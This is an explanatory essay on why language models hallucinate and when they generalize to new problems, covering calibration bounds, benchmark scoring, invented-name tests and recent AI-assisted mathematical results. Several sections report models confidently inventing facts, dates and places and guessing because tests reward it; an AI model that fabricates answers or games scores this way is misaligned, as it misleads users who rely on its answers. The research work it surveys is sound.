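Suppose a collection contains 100 million mentions of people's birthdays, in random order. A mention is a singleton if that person's birthday appears nowhere else in the collection. The last mention introduces a new person only if it is a singleton. Every mention is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one introduces a new person equals the share of mentions that are singletons. The chance is almost the same for the next mention someone writes. If 20 million of the 100 million are singletons, the next mention has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

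The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, not by the number of different people. Suppose 20 million of 100 million mentions are singletons, and the other 80 million cover 800,000 famous people with 100 mentions each. Singletons then account for 96% of the people, but the singleton rate is only 20%. A model may well memorize the singletons themselves, but they matter because their number indicates how much is missing from the training data.

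Collecting more text doesn't necessarily lower the rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

### Why a calibrated model has to make things up

Kalai and Vempala turned this estimate into a lower limit on hallucination. They considered a base model that writes freely, without a prompt, and made these assumptions:

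1. The training texts are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and each states at most one fact.
2. Everything in the training data is true.
3. Plausible false statements far outnumber true ones.
4. The facts are arbitrary, so the training data gives no hint about which of the unseen statements are true.
5. The model is calibrated, or nearly so.

Calibration has a special meaning here, based on grouping all possible statements by how likely the model is to produce them. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of its output as of real text.

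In the birthday example, true statements missing from the training data make up about 20% of real text. A model that never produced an unseen statement would be badly calibrated, because unseen statements would get 0% of its output but account for about 20% of real text. A model that produced a few made-up birthdays very often would also be badly calibrated, because those particular statements would hardly ever occur in real text. To match real text, a model has to spread about 20% of its output over the unseen statements. It can't favour the true ones, and each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so nearly all of this output is false.

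Calibration is a low standard, because a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would be perfectly calibrated but almost always wrong.

With at least 99% confidence, Kalai and Vempala's limit is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training texts. This doesn't actually work for birthdays. With 364 false dates for each true one, the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which is far more than the singleton rate of 0.20. The formula suits facts with vastly more false versions, such as who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about such things appear only once. A calibrated model would then make up about half of its statements of this kind.

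*Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives a tighter limit from a classification test. Half of the test statements are true and half are random false ones, and the model accepts a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. The proof shows that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ.

δ measures calibration at a single threshold, as the difference between the share of real text the model would accept and the share of its own output it would accept. A model that accepts only what it has seen rejects a fifth of the true birthdays. True birthdays make up half of the test, so the model gets 10% of the test wrong, and doubling that error rate gives the 20%. If the model only repeats its training data, δ is also 20%, and the limit disappears.

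For arbitrary facts, the 2025 result becomes

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where W is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. This version allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as a valid answer. With 20% singletons, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the limit for a calibrated model is

0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18.

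So at least 18% of its answers would be false if people asked about birthdays as often as the training data mentions them. By the same theorem, some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1%, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

Base models tend to be calibrated because they are trained to minimize cross-entropy loss. If scaling a whole group of probabilities up or down would reduce that loss, training would normally make the change. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but after reinforcement learning they no longer did.

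### Changing the share of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by varying the singleton rate. They started with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and repeated some records much more than others to change the singleton rate.

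As that share rose from 0% to 100%, hallucinations rose from about 0% to about 50% of the generated records. A bigram model can easily splice two records together. If two films have the same director, it may follow the cast and title of one with the genre and year of the other.

A hallucination rate of 50% when every record is a singleton doesn't violate the theorem, because miscalibration rose too and the formula subtracts it. But the singleton rate alone doesn't determine the hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation varied with the model and the data, so they use the theorem only as a guide to the direction of the effect.

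The formula also suggests that making a model less calibrated could reduce its errors. Miao and Kearns tested this by counting about 6% of the training records twice. The model then produced those records more often and its uncertain combinations less often, and hallucinations fell by half in some cases. The effect disappeared when they counted every record twice, because that restored the original proportions.

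They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two T5 and two GPT-2, on made-up biographies. Here too, fewer singletons meant fewer hallucinations. In one run, where about 28% of the biographies were singletons, T5-Small's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40% when 5% of the training examples were repeated extra times in the last third of training.

The paper's headline figure of 40% doesn't hold for the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots. Late repetition increased their hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages had little or no effect on any of the four models.

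The benefit also depends on the model being free to choose its subject. When it can write a biography of anyone, it can favour the people who appear most often in its training data, but it can't do this when a user asks about one obscure person. Miao and Kearns measured errors on such direct questions separately. For T5-Small, these errors stayed at about the same level after the repetition began, whereas with ordinary training they kept falling slowly while hallucinations stayed high.

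### What the limit doesn't cover

The argument doesn't apply to facts that the training data repeats. Most scholarly papers appear in several reference lists, catalogues and CVs, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must make up references. The blended references that models produce need another explanation, such as overshadowing or too little capacity to store every paper. The argument also doesn't apply to systematic facts like sums, because a model can learn the rule.

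It also applies only to models that are calibrated in the special sense above. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a counterexample, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is poorly calibrated because it imitates real text very badly.

The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread. People usually call a model calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, and a chatbot could meet that standard while declining every question about an unknown birthday. The theorem rules this out only for a model that must also reproduce the distribution of its training text.

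Developers can therefore train a base model to abstain, and the fine-tuning data largely determines how it responds when it lacks the answer. It is still unclear why finished models guess so often.

### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* puts much of the blame on how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess might raise a model's score and can't lower it.

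Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One replies "I don't know" to the other 40. The other guesses and gets 4 of them right, so it wins 64 to 60 despite giving 36 false answers. If the test deducted a point for each false answer, the guessing model would lose 28 to 60. Of the ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

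The proposed remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%.

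The paper recommends adding these thresholds to the tests that developers already compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench. It argues that a few separate hallucination tests won't outweigh all the others that reward guessing. Without a stated threshold, a model also has no way to determine how cautious to be.

This argument is about incentives, and test scores affect a model only if developers train or choose it for its scores. The reinforcement learning experiments by Kang, Wallace and colleagues do support the central claim, since the reward for abstaining determined whether their models guessed.

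### Guessing rates in current models

Some tests do penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models must answer from memory, without web search, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident.

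A second language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The firm then calculates

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

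This formula excludes correct answers. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, 18 wrong and 2 partially right, and declines the other 10, its hallucination rate is 18/30, or 60%, even though only 18% of its replies were wrong.

Rates differ widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the highest rate here. The rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from the firm's October 2026 results, and the two lowest come from its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Effort is how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

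| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Models that know more don't necessarily guess less often. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, answering 79% of the questions correctly, and GPT-6.2 Astra is second. Fable also has the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it must get about 12% of the questions wrong. Since 21% of its replies aren't fully correct, its hallucination rate, the share of those replies that are wrong, must be about 57%.

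A model can have a high hallucination rate and still have good judgement. The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a model is 80% sure of every answer, and its confidence is accurate, it should answer everything. Out of 100 questions, it would get 80 right and 20 wrong. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, because it didn't decline any of the 20 questions it couldn't answer correctly. If the score subtracted 9 points for a wrong answer, the same model should decline every question.

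A low rate can also be misleading, since a model that declines to answer every question scores 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. The rate is most useful alongside accuracy, which has improved a great deal since the test came out in November 2025. At that time, the best accuracy was 39% and the best net score was 4.8. Artificial Analysis has since made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy.

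### Names that don't exist

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer that a model might know. Jung and Gonen (2026) built *PHANTOMBENCH* from 62,411 names of things that don't exist, so that there would be nothing for a model to know.

Of these invented names, 36,901 are technical terms. A program cut up real words and joined the pieces, turning "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term with real or blended words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". The other 25,510 are names of events, places and creative works. For these, the program took a common pattern from real names, such as "Battle for", and attached a rarer word or phrase, such as "Wagner". Other results include the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival and the Dock Hill miners' strike.

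The program produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for each one in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 28% that appeared there. They also limited how often each pattern could recur, which left the final 62,411.

They asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, when it happened or began, and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each reply as abstaining or not, and in a check on 120 replies it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The hallucination rate here is the share of all replies that don't abstain, so it isn't comparable with the AA-Omniscience rate.

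The table gives results for smaller sets of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names. In each cell, the first percentage is for terms and the second for names:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 / 7 | 26 / 8 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 / 4 | 9 / 16 | 4 / 12 | 3 / 19 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 / 48 | 87 / 86 | 69 / 77 | 85 / 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4 / 5 | 55 / 62 | 55 / 56 | 73 / 80 |
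| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 / 14 | 40 / 38 | 22 / 26 | 31 / 34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 / 9 | 37 / 19 | 7 / 11 | 19 / 22 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 / 9 | 42 / 31 | 14 / 14 | 27 / 28 |

When asked whether something invented exists, most of these models usually abstain or say it doesn't. A question about when or where it happened presupposes that it exists, and many models accept that premise. GPT-OSS wrongly accepted only 4% of the terms as real when asked directly, but it gave a location for 73% of them. Asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York.

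Newer Gemini models didn't always do better than older ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than 3.5 Flash in seven of the eight columns of results, which count terms and names separately. It did better than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four questions about names but worse on all four about terms. Gemini 4 has since replaced these models at the top of Google's range, and its low guessing rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that it might do better on these questions.

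Size and specialist training didn't reliably help either. In the Qwen 3 family, errors mostly fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion model named a place for 43% of the invented events and works, compared with 16% for the 14-billion model. SaulLM, a model specialized in law, accepted 90% of the invented legal terms, while a general model from the same family accepted 64%. But a medical version of Gemma did much better than the general one, with 47% compared to 90%.

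Models made things up more often about names that looked more plausible. Jung and Gonen measured plausibility in several ways, including how probable a language model found the name and how closely it resembled the real name it came from. Both measures correlated weakly with the hallucination rate, with rank correlations of about 0.2, but the direction was the same in all seven models compared. Resemblance to real names probably makes it harder for a model to detect that it has no information.

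### Caution and its costs

A model can avoid inventing things by often declining to answer, which partly explains some of the best results. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained the most on invented names, but they also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Most models distinguished invented names from common real ones to some extent.

Models had more trouble with rare real names, meaning those with at most 15 matches in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question and kind of name, Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.78 with those for rare real names, but only at 0.31 with those for common ones. Models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare names, for instance by saying that they didn't know the term or suggesting a similar one. So a model that learns to decline unfamiliar names will probably also decline some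 real diseases and laws.

A reply that counts as an abstention can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such replies and found false claims in 11. Mistral 7B, for example, replied that the Delta Air train crash wasn't widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in 2017.

Web search often helps, because a search for an invented name finds nothing. Jung and Gonen also used it to check their list of invented names. Gemini with search flagged 4.6% of the names in the smaller sets as real, and removing them hardly changed the results.

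A more serious problem is that a new name can have an obvious meaning. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" would naturally mean skin inflammation caused by that drug. A model that gives this definition without a caveat counts as hallucinating, although a doctor might give the same one. The hallucination rates for questions about meaning therefore probably overstate how much the models made up. Questions about dates and places are a better test, because people can rarely work out from a name when or where something began.

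## New combinations of familiar parts, and when they come out right

A doctor can work out what "levamisole dermatitis" would mean from its familiar parts. A model that could do this reliably would correctly answer many questions its training data doesn't cover. Critics often argue that neural networks can't, because they only interpolate and therefore fail on anything new.

### What the argument needs

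The argument's premises are that a model is reliable only between its training examples and that a new problem doesn't lie between them. If both are true, a model's successes must be memorized answers or small variations on them.

Whether the premises are true depends on what "between" means. If it means inside the convex hull of the training data, the first premise is false, because image classifiers do well on new photos even though nearly every new photo lies outside the hull of the training photos. If it means a blend of learned representations, the second premise is doubtful, because a blend can be something nobody has seen before. Theorists also use "interpolation" to mean fitting the training data exactly, but that implies nothing about new inputs. For the argument to work, "between" must have a single meaning that covers everything models get right but excludes new problems.

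The most promising explanation for when new combinations come out right is similarity to the training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, works on questions like those in the training data and breaks down when questions differ even moderately from them.

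They support this with a theorem, which says that with high probability

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Δ measures how much the test questions differ from the training questions, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If every test question is of a kind absent from the training data, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem limits the damage from small changes, but it doesn't imply that large changes cause damage, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

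### Shifting letters

Zhao and colleagues trained language models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models, which had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, learned two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, returning to A after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each question gave a string and two operations, and the model had to write the string after each operation.

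| Kind of test | Example of training | Example of test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same operations | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| New combination | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| One new operation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Only new operations | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

The last two rows show little, because a model trained only on F1 has no information about what F2 does, and a person with the same information couldn't answer either. The second row is the fair test because training included F2 in both positions and only the pair was new.

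On that test, the model wrote the first step correctly every time but almost always got the answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues explain that it followed the most similar pair from its training. The rare correct answers fit this explanation, because a model that applies the wrong operation can still get the right answer when both operations give the same result. For example, either one turns ANAN into NANA. This happens for only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01% in the table.

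In the training data, though, F1 came second whenever F2 came first, so "after F2, do F1" fits those examples as well as the general rule does. The model would be much less likely to learn that shortcut in a test with twenty operations and most of their pairs in the training data.

In another experiment, a model trained on F1 F2 got every answer right on F2 F1 but every intermediate step wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the model could repeat its usual steps and still reach the right string. When the researchers added a third operation for which order does matter, swapping the order reduced the score to zero.

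Changing the length of the string was just as damaging. Models trained only on four-letter strings got 100% on four letters and 0% on two, three, five and six. In one test, the model had to apply F1 and then F2 to IGLLQ. F1 gives VTYYD, and F2 turns that into TYYDV, the correct answer. The model answered TYYV, which has four letters like all its training examples and would be correct for IGLL, as though the Q weren't there. Results improved when the researchers joined training examples together and cut them into segments, which exposed the model to more than one length.

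The researchers changed the format by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question. Accuracy fell as they changed more tokens, and insertions lowered it the most. Some of these edits change the task as well as the format. Deleting one of two operations, for instance, leaves a one-step question, which is new to a model trained only on two-step questions.

### From letter strings to large models

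Small models are useful here because researchers can control all their training data. The experiments show that a network can answer every familiar question perfectly, with neat intermediate steps, without having learned the general rule. Nobody could show this as clearly for a commercial model whose training data is secret.

Large models won't necessarily do the same. The small models' training data gave no indication that the length of a string could vary. A large model's trillions of training tokens include words of many lengths and instructions in many combinations, so a shortcut that works for one pattern keeps failing on others, and training discourages it.

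To address this difference, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two larger open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the letter tasks. Both answered every familiar question correctly. On new combinations, Llama got 8.5% right and Qwen got 0.01%. After training on two-step questions, neither got more than 0.3% of the one-step or three-step questions right.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps with 128 examples each. That is about 3 million examples, several times the number of four-letter strings that exist. That much training on one narrow pattern could make a flexible model rigid. The researchers fine-tuned the models because they gave random answers at first, but "F1" has no meaning until someone defines it. Explaining the two operations in plain words would test more directly what the models had already learned.

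The small models also quickly learned the missing kind of question when it was included in further training. About 0.015% of the training data was generally enough. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But so few examples could hardly teach an operation from nothing, so the models probably already had most of what they needed.

### Faces between two extremes

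Image generators can fill some gaps without any such examples. For *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024), Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues trained a diffusion model on photos of celebrities who were either clearly smiling or clearly not. To remove mild smiles, they kept a photo only if five classifiers all confidently agreed with its label. They then tried to generate mild smiles with the model.

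Ordinary sampling gave almost only the two extremes. The researchers therefore changed the sampling method, while leaving the training as it was. Instead of using a classifier to guide each picture towards one label, they guided it towards "smiling" and "not smiling" at the same time. If s is the classifier's probability that the face is smiling, this favours pictures in proportion to

p(x) × [s(1 − s)]³⁰,

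where p(x) is the diffusion model's own probability for the picture. The product s(1 − s) is 0.25 for an ambiguous face with s = 0.5, but only 0.0099 for a clear smile with s = 0.99. Raised to the 30th power, that is a preference of about 10⁴² to 1 for the ambiguous face. The classifier supplies the push, but the diffusion model still has to supply a realistic face, and it did.

A separate classifier rated 10,000 of the new pictures. The ratings had a KL divergence of 0.61 from an even spread between "not smiling" and "smiling", compared with 3.5 for ordinary sampling. The method also worked for age and for blond and black hair. A model trained on only 5,000 photos still produced intermediate smiles, although it seemed to memorize some of the photos.

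The filter could have missed a few mild smiles, so Deschenaux and colleagues repeated the test with artificial pictures. Each showed a small white circle on black, always in the left or right fifth of the picture. With the same sampling method, 78% of the generated pictures had the circle in the middle three fifths, where no training picture had one. About 4% had no circle or two circles. This rules out leakage, but it's an easy case, because image networks of this kind apply the same weights at every position, which makes them well suited to drawing a familiar shape in a new position.

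A model can produce mild smiles and circles in the middle even though they are new relative to its training data, so it doesn't fail on everything unfamiliar. These are still interpolations in an everyday sense, since they lie between two extremes in the training data. Going further is harder. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers got faces with green lips from a model trained without any, but they had to train the guiding classifier on artificial examples.

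The same kind of blending can produce a mild smile or an impossible hand. Triaridis and colleagues found generated hands with two thumbs, which they describe as a mixture of the backs of a left and a right hand. The network's calculation doesn't distinguish sensible mixtures from wrong ones. Whether a mixture comes out right depends on what exists between the examples. People smile to every degree, but no hand is halfway between left and right. Sometimes it is unclear what the intermediate should be. Deschenaux and colleagues point out that a mixture of blond and black hair could be brown or half of each. Their models also struggled to produce intermediate rotations of three-dimensional objects.

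### A counterexample to Erdős

In mathematics, a new combination of ideas either works or it doesn't. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates this with nine points, which give 8 such pairs in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid.

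Erdős found that a finer grid does better. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point has only 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If the grid is shrunk so that √65 becomes one unit, every point far enough from the edge has 16 neighbours one unit away. Using √1,105 instead, where 1,105 is 5 × 13 × 17, gives 32. But these longer distances need a larger grid, so the gain grows extremely slowly with the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of n points could do much better, and that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs one unit apart stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

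The model proved this false. For some fixed δ above zero, there are infinitely many values of n for which n points can have at least n^(1+δ) pairs. Its proof didn't give a value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works.

Grid points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems, which form grids in many dimensions, and projected those grids back onto the flat sheet. Erdős had used more and more primes within one number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. Number theorists already had the theorems that guarantee such systems exist.

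OpenAI asked nine mathematicians to comment, and they published their views in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The paper explains why people had missed the construction. Thomas Bloom writes that a mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something nearly everyone believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the right theory. Sawin adds that the most natural generalization, replacing Erdős's number system with any other single one, gives exactly Erdős's result again, so there is no sign that the choice matters.

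Timothy Gowers tries to measure how hard the proof was to find by the hints an expert would need. His first hints are to look for a counterexample and to generalize the known construction. Sawin suggested another hint, to try a series of growing number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and that experts would have needed a longer one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's famous 2010s proof about a related problem. He also expected AI to soon solve problems that would be harder to explain away like this.

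The result was therefore a new combination of familiar parts. If that counts as interpolation between known ideas, so does a lot of good human mathematics. The claim that models only interpolate would then no longer imply that they fail on new problems, which is what the argument was meant to show.

### Old techniques and a faster algorithm

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and researchers had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on this assumption. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered.

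The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992. For a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps before any overhead, so the algorithm has no practical use yet. The algorithm matters because it disproves the assumption, as well as a similar one about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

Here too, much of the material already existed. Earlier researchers had shown that a fast method for a problem about triangles in networks would give a fast method for 3SUM. They mostly used this connection to argue that the triangle problem must be hard. Claude's algorithm solves a case of the triangle problem by multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers and computing only selected entries of the result. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) report in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* that it does this by modifying multiplication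 techniques from 1981 and 1982. They then found a different algorithm that needs no such multiplication and extended the result to sums of five, seven or any other odd number of terms.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can cope with unfamiliar tasks by placing it in game-like environments where it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

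Predictions that models would keep failing such tasks were wrong. But we can't tell from the score how new the games still were to the models by then, because developers had eight months to train them on similar games and don't publish their training data. The last 30 points also came from changing the setup around the model, so the network alone doesn't account for the whole result.

### Search, checking and long reasoning

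A system that can only recombine familiar pieces might still reach new results if it tries enough combinations and something rejects the bad ones. Some of what happened in mathematics worked this way.

Scientific American reports that the unit distance proof came after hundreds of pages of reasoning. The nine outside experts saw only an edited version. One of them, Arul Shankar, writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model went quickly through a vast range of ideas, most of them attempts at a counterexample, and worked out the proof methodically once it reached the crucial idea. OpenAI says the model is general-purpose and had no added software to steer it through proof strategies. The search therefore took place mainly in the model's written reasoning.

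The success was also selected from among many problems, since OpenAI had given the model a whole collection of Erdős's questions. Success rates on such lists can be low. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. That is impressive for problems people had left unsolved, but it makes the published proofs a poor guide to how the agent does on a typical problem.

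Checking a chatbot's proofs matters as much as generating them. Liam Price, a hobbyist who has solved several Erdős problems with chatbots, gives each proposed proof to a fresh copy of the chatbot to look for errors, and repeats this until a proof seems to hold. Mathematicians then check the result. Someone also has to check that the answer is new. Price and a friend announced an AI solution to one problem on Christmas Day 2025, and within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more in the literature.

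But search and checking can't be the whole explanation. If a proof requires 20 choices with 10 options each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to try blindly. The model has to recognize which options are promising, and it must have learned to do that from other problems. It also has to make very few mistakes, or catch them. If a proof has 500 steps and each is 99% reliable, the whole proof is right only 0.7% of the time. At 99.99% per step, that rises to 95%.

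The model's persistence probably gave it an advantage over people who knew the same theorems. Scientific American quotes Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, who thinks the assembled experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent the same time looking. She also noticed that the model hadn't credited very similar ideas in the literature. Those ideas make the proof look closer to the model's training data, although nobody had found it before.

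### Must a model compute the exact rule?

Rocha and colleagues propose a different test for when a model will be right on new inputs. They argue that a model generalizes only if it computes the rule that generated the data, meaning that its parts and operations correspond to those of the real process in a way that guarantees agreement everywhere. A program that multiplies x by itself meets this standard for x², but a ReLU network trained on examples of x² doesn't, because its graph consists of straight segments and is slightly wrong even between the training examples.

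Small errors matter more when one calculation feeds into another. Suppose each stage adds an error of 0.0001 and doubles whatever error it receives. The error is negligible after one stage but about 105 after 20. A stage that computes the exact rule adds no error, however long the chain. Rocha and colleagues use this difference to explain why networks that are accurate on single steps can fail on long chains.

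They don't reject neural networks altogether, but they care which components determine the final answer. A network can suggest candidate programs, for example, as long as the system then runs the chosen program exactly. They cite Li and colleagues, who used an earlier version of ARC-AGI to compare models that write a program for each puzzle with models that predict the answer directly. Writing programs worked better for precise calculation and for combining several concepts, while direct prediction worked better for fuzzier visual patterns.

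Their main experiment on new inputs uses the function sin(x² + y²). They trained on 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre and tested at distances from 2.2 to 4. In terms of u = x² + y², training covered 1 to 4.84 and testing 4.84 to 16. A sine wave repeats every 2π, or about 6.28. A test point with u = 8 therefore has the same value as one with u = 1.72, which is inside the training range, but a test point with u = 6 has no counterpart a whole number of periods away in that range.

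By this reasoning, the training data already determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant test points. A search program that built formulas from a fixed set of operations found sin(x² + y²) and got these points right to within rounding error. Six neural networks, averaged together, had an error of 4.43 on them, although the function stays between −1 and 1. The networks did no better on these points than on the others.

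There are reasons to doubt the figure of 56.3%. The training data covers only 61% of one wave, so it never shows the wave repeating. The search could find a repeating formula only because the researchers had put the sine function on its list of operations. When they removed sine, the search returned a wrong formula, though its poor fit was a warning sign. If we accept the formula found with sine, it gives the answers at all the distant points, including the 43.7% that the researchers count as undetermined. The data also had no noise, which let the correct formula beat its rivals by about thirty orders of magnitude. Real-world measurements would rarely single out one formula so clearly.

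The criterion is also stricter than most tasks require. There is no known formula for a mild smile, and a generated face only has to look right. A network can even be right for the wrong reason, as when the default answer "low income" happens to be correct for an unfamiliar group. Rocha and colleagues could reply that this is luck and will fail elsewhere. They say that high accuracy on new cases wouldn't refute them, and they require exact agreement on test cases chosen to be as difficult as possible. This makes the criterion hard to disprove but also less informative about models that are nearly always right. They acknowledge that it isn't a theorem.

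The mathematical results are hard to reconcile with the criterion. An ordinary trained network wrote a long, correct proof of something new. Checking afterwards only removes wrong proofs, so the network still had to write the correct one. So either training on examples can produce exact logical steps without a person building them in, or approximation can be enough.

Written reasoning may make this possible. In a chain of numerical calculations, every small error passes to the next stage. A language model picks a definite token at each step, so a small error in its probabilities affects later steps only if it changes the token. Rounding the output this way can stop errors from building up, and a chain of several hundred steps can then be correct throughout. Rocha and colleagues rightly point out that rounding doesn't make the network itself exact. The model can also reread a line and correct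 it.

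## Recognizing inputs outside the data, and filling the gaps

Rereading an answer helps only if something distinguishes a sound line from an invented one. One clue is whether the input resembles the training data. There are three separate questions here: whether a model's activity changes when an input is unfamiliar, whether an outside observer can detect that change, and whether the model acts on it, for instance by declining to answer. Researchers have often found a clear signal that an input was unfamiliar inside models that answered anyway.

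### Probability, distance and disagreement

The simplest detector uses only a classifier's output and flags an input if the top probability falls below a threshold, such as 90%. Kang, Setlur and colleagues help explain why this often works. Unfamiliar inputs tend to push the output towards the default answer, which usually spreads the probability over several labels. But some defaults are very confident. If a hospital trains a classifier on scans of which 98% are healthy, its default is 98% "healthy", so a scan unlike any in the training set can easily go unflagged. The detector also wrongly flags familiar but ambiguous inputs, such as a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7.

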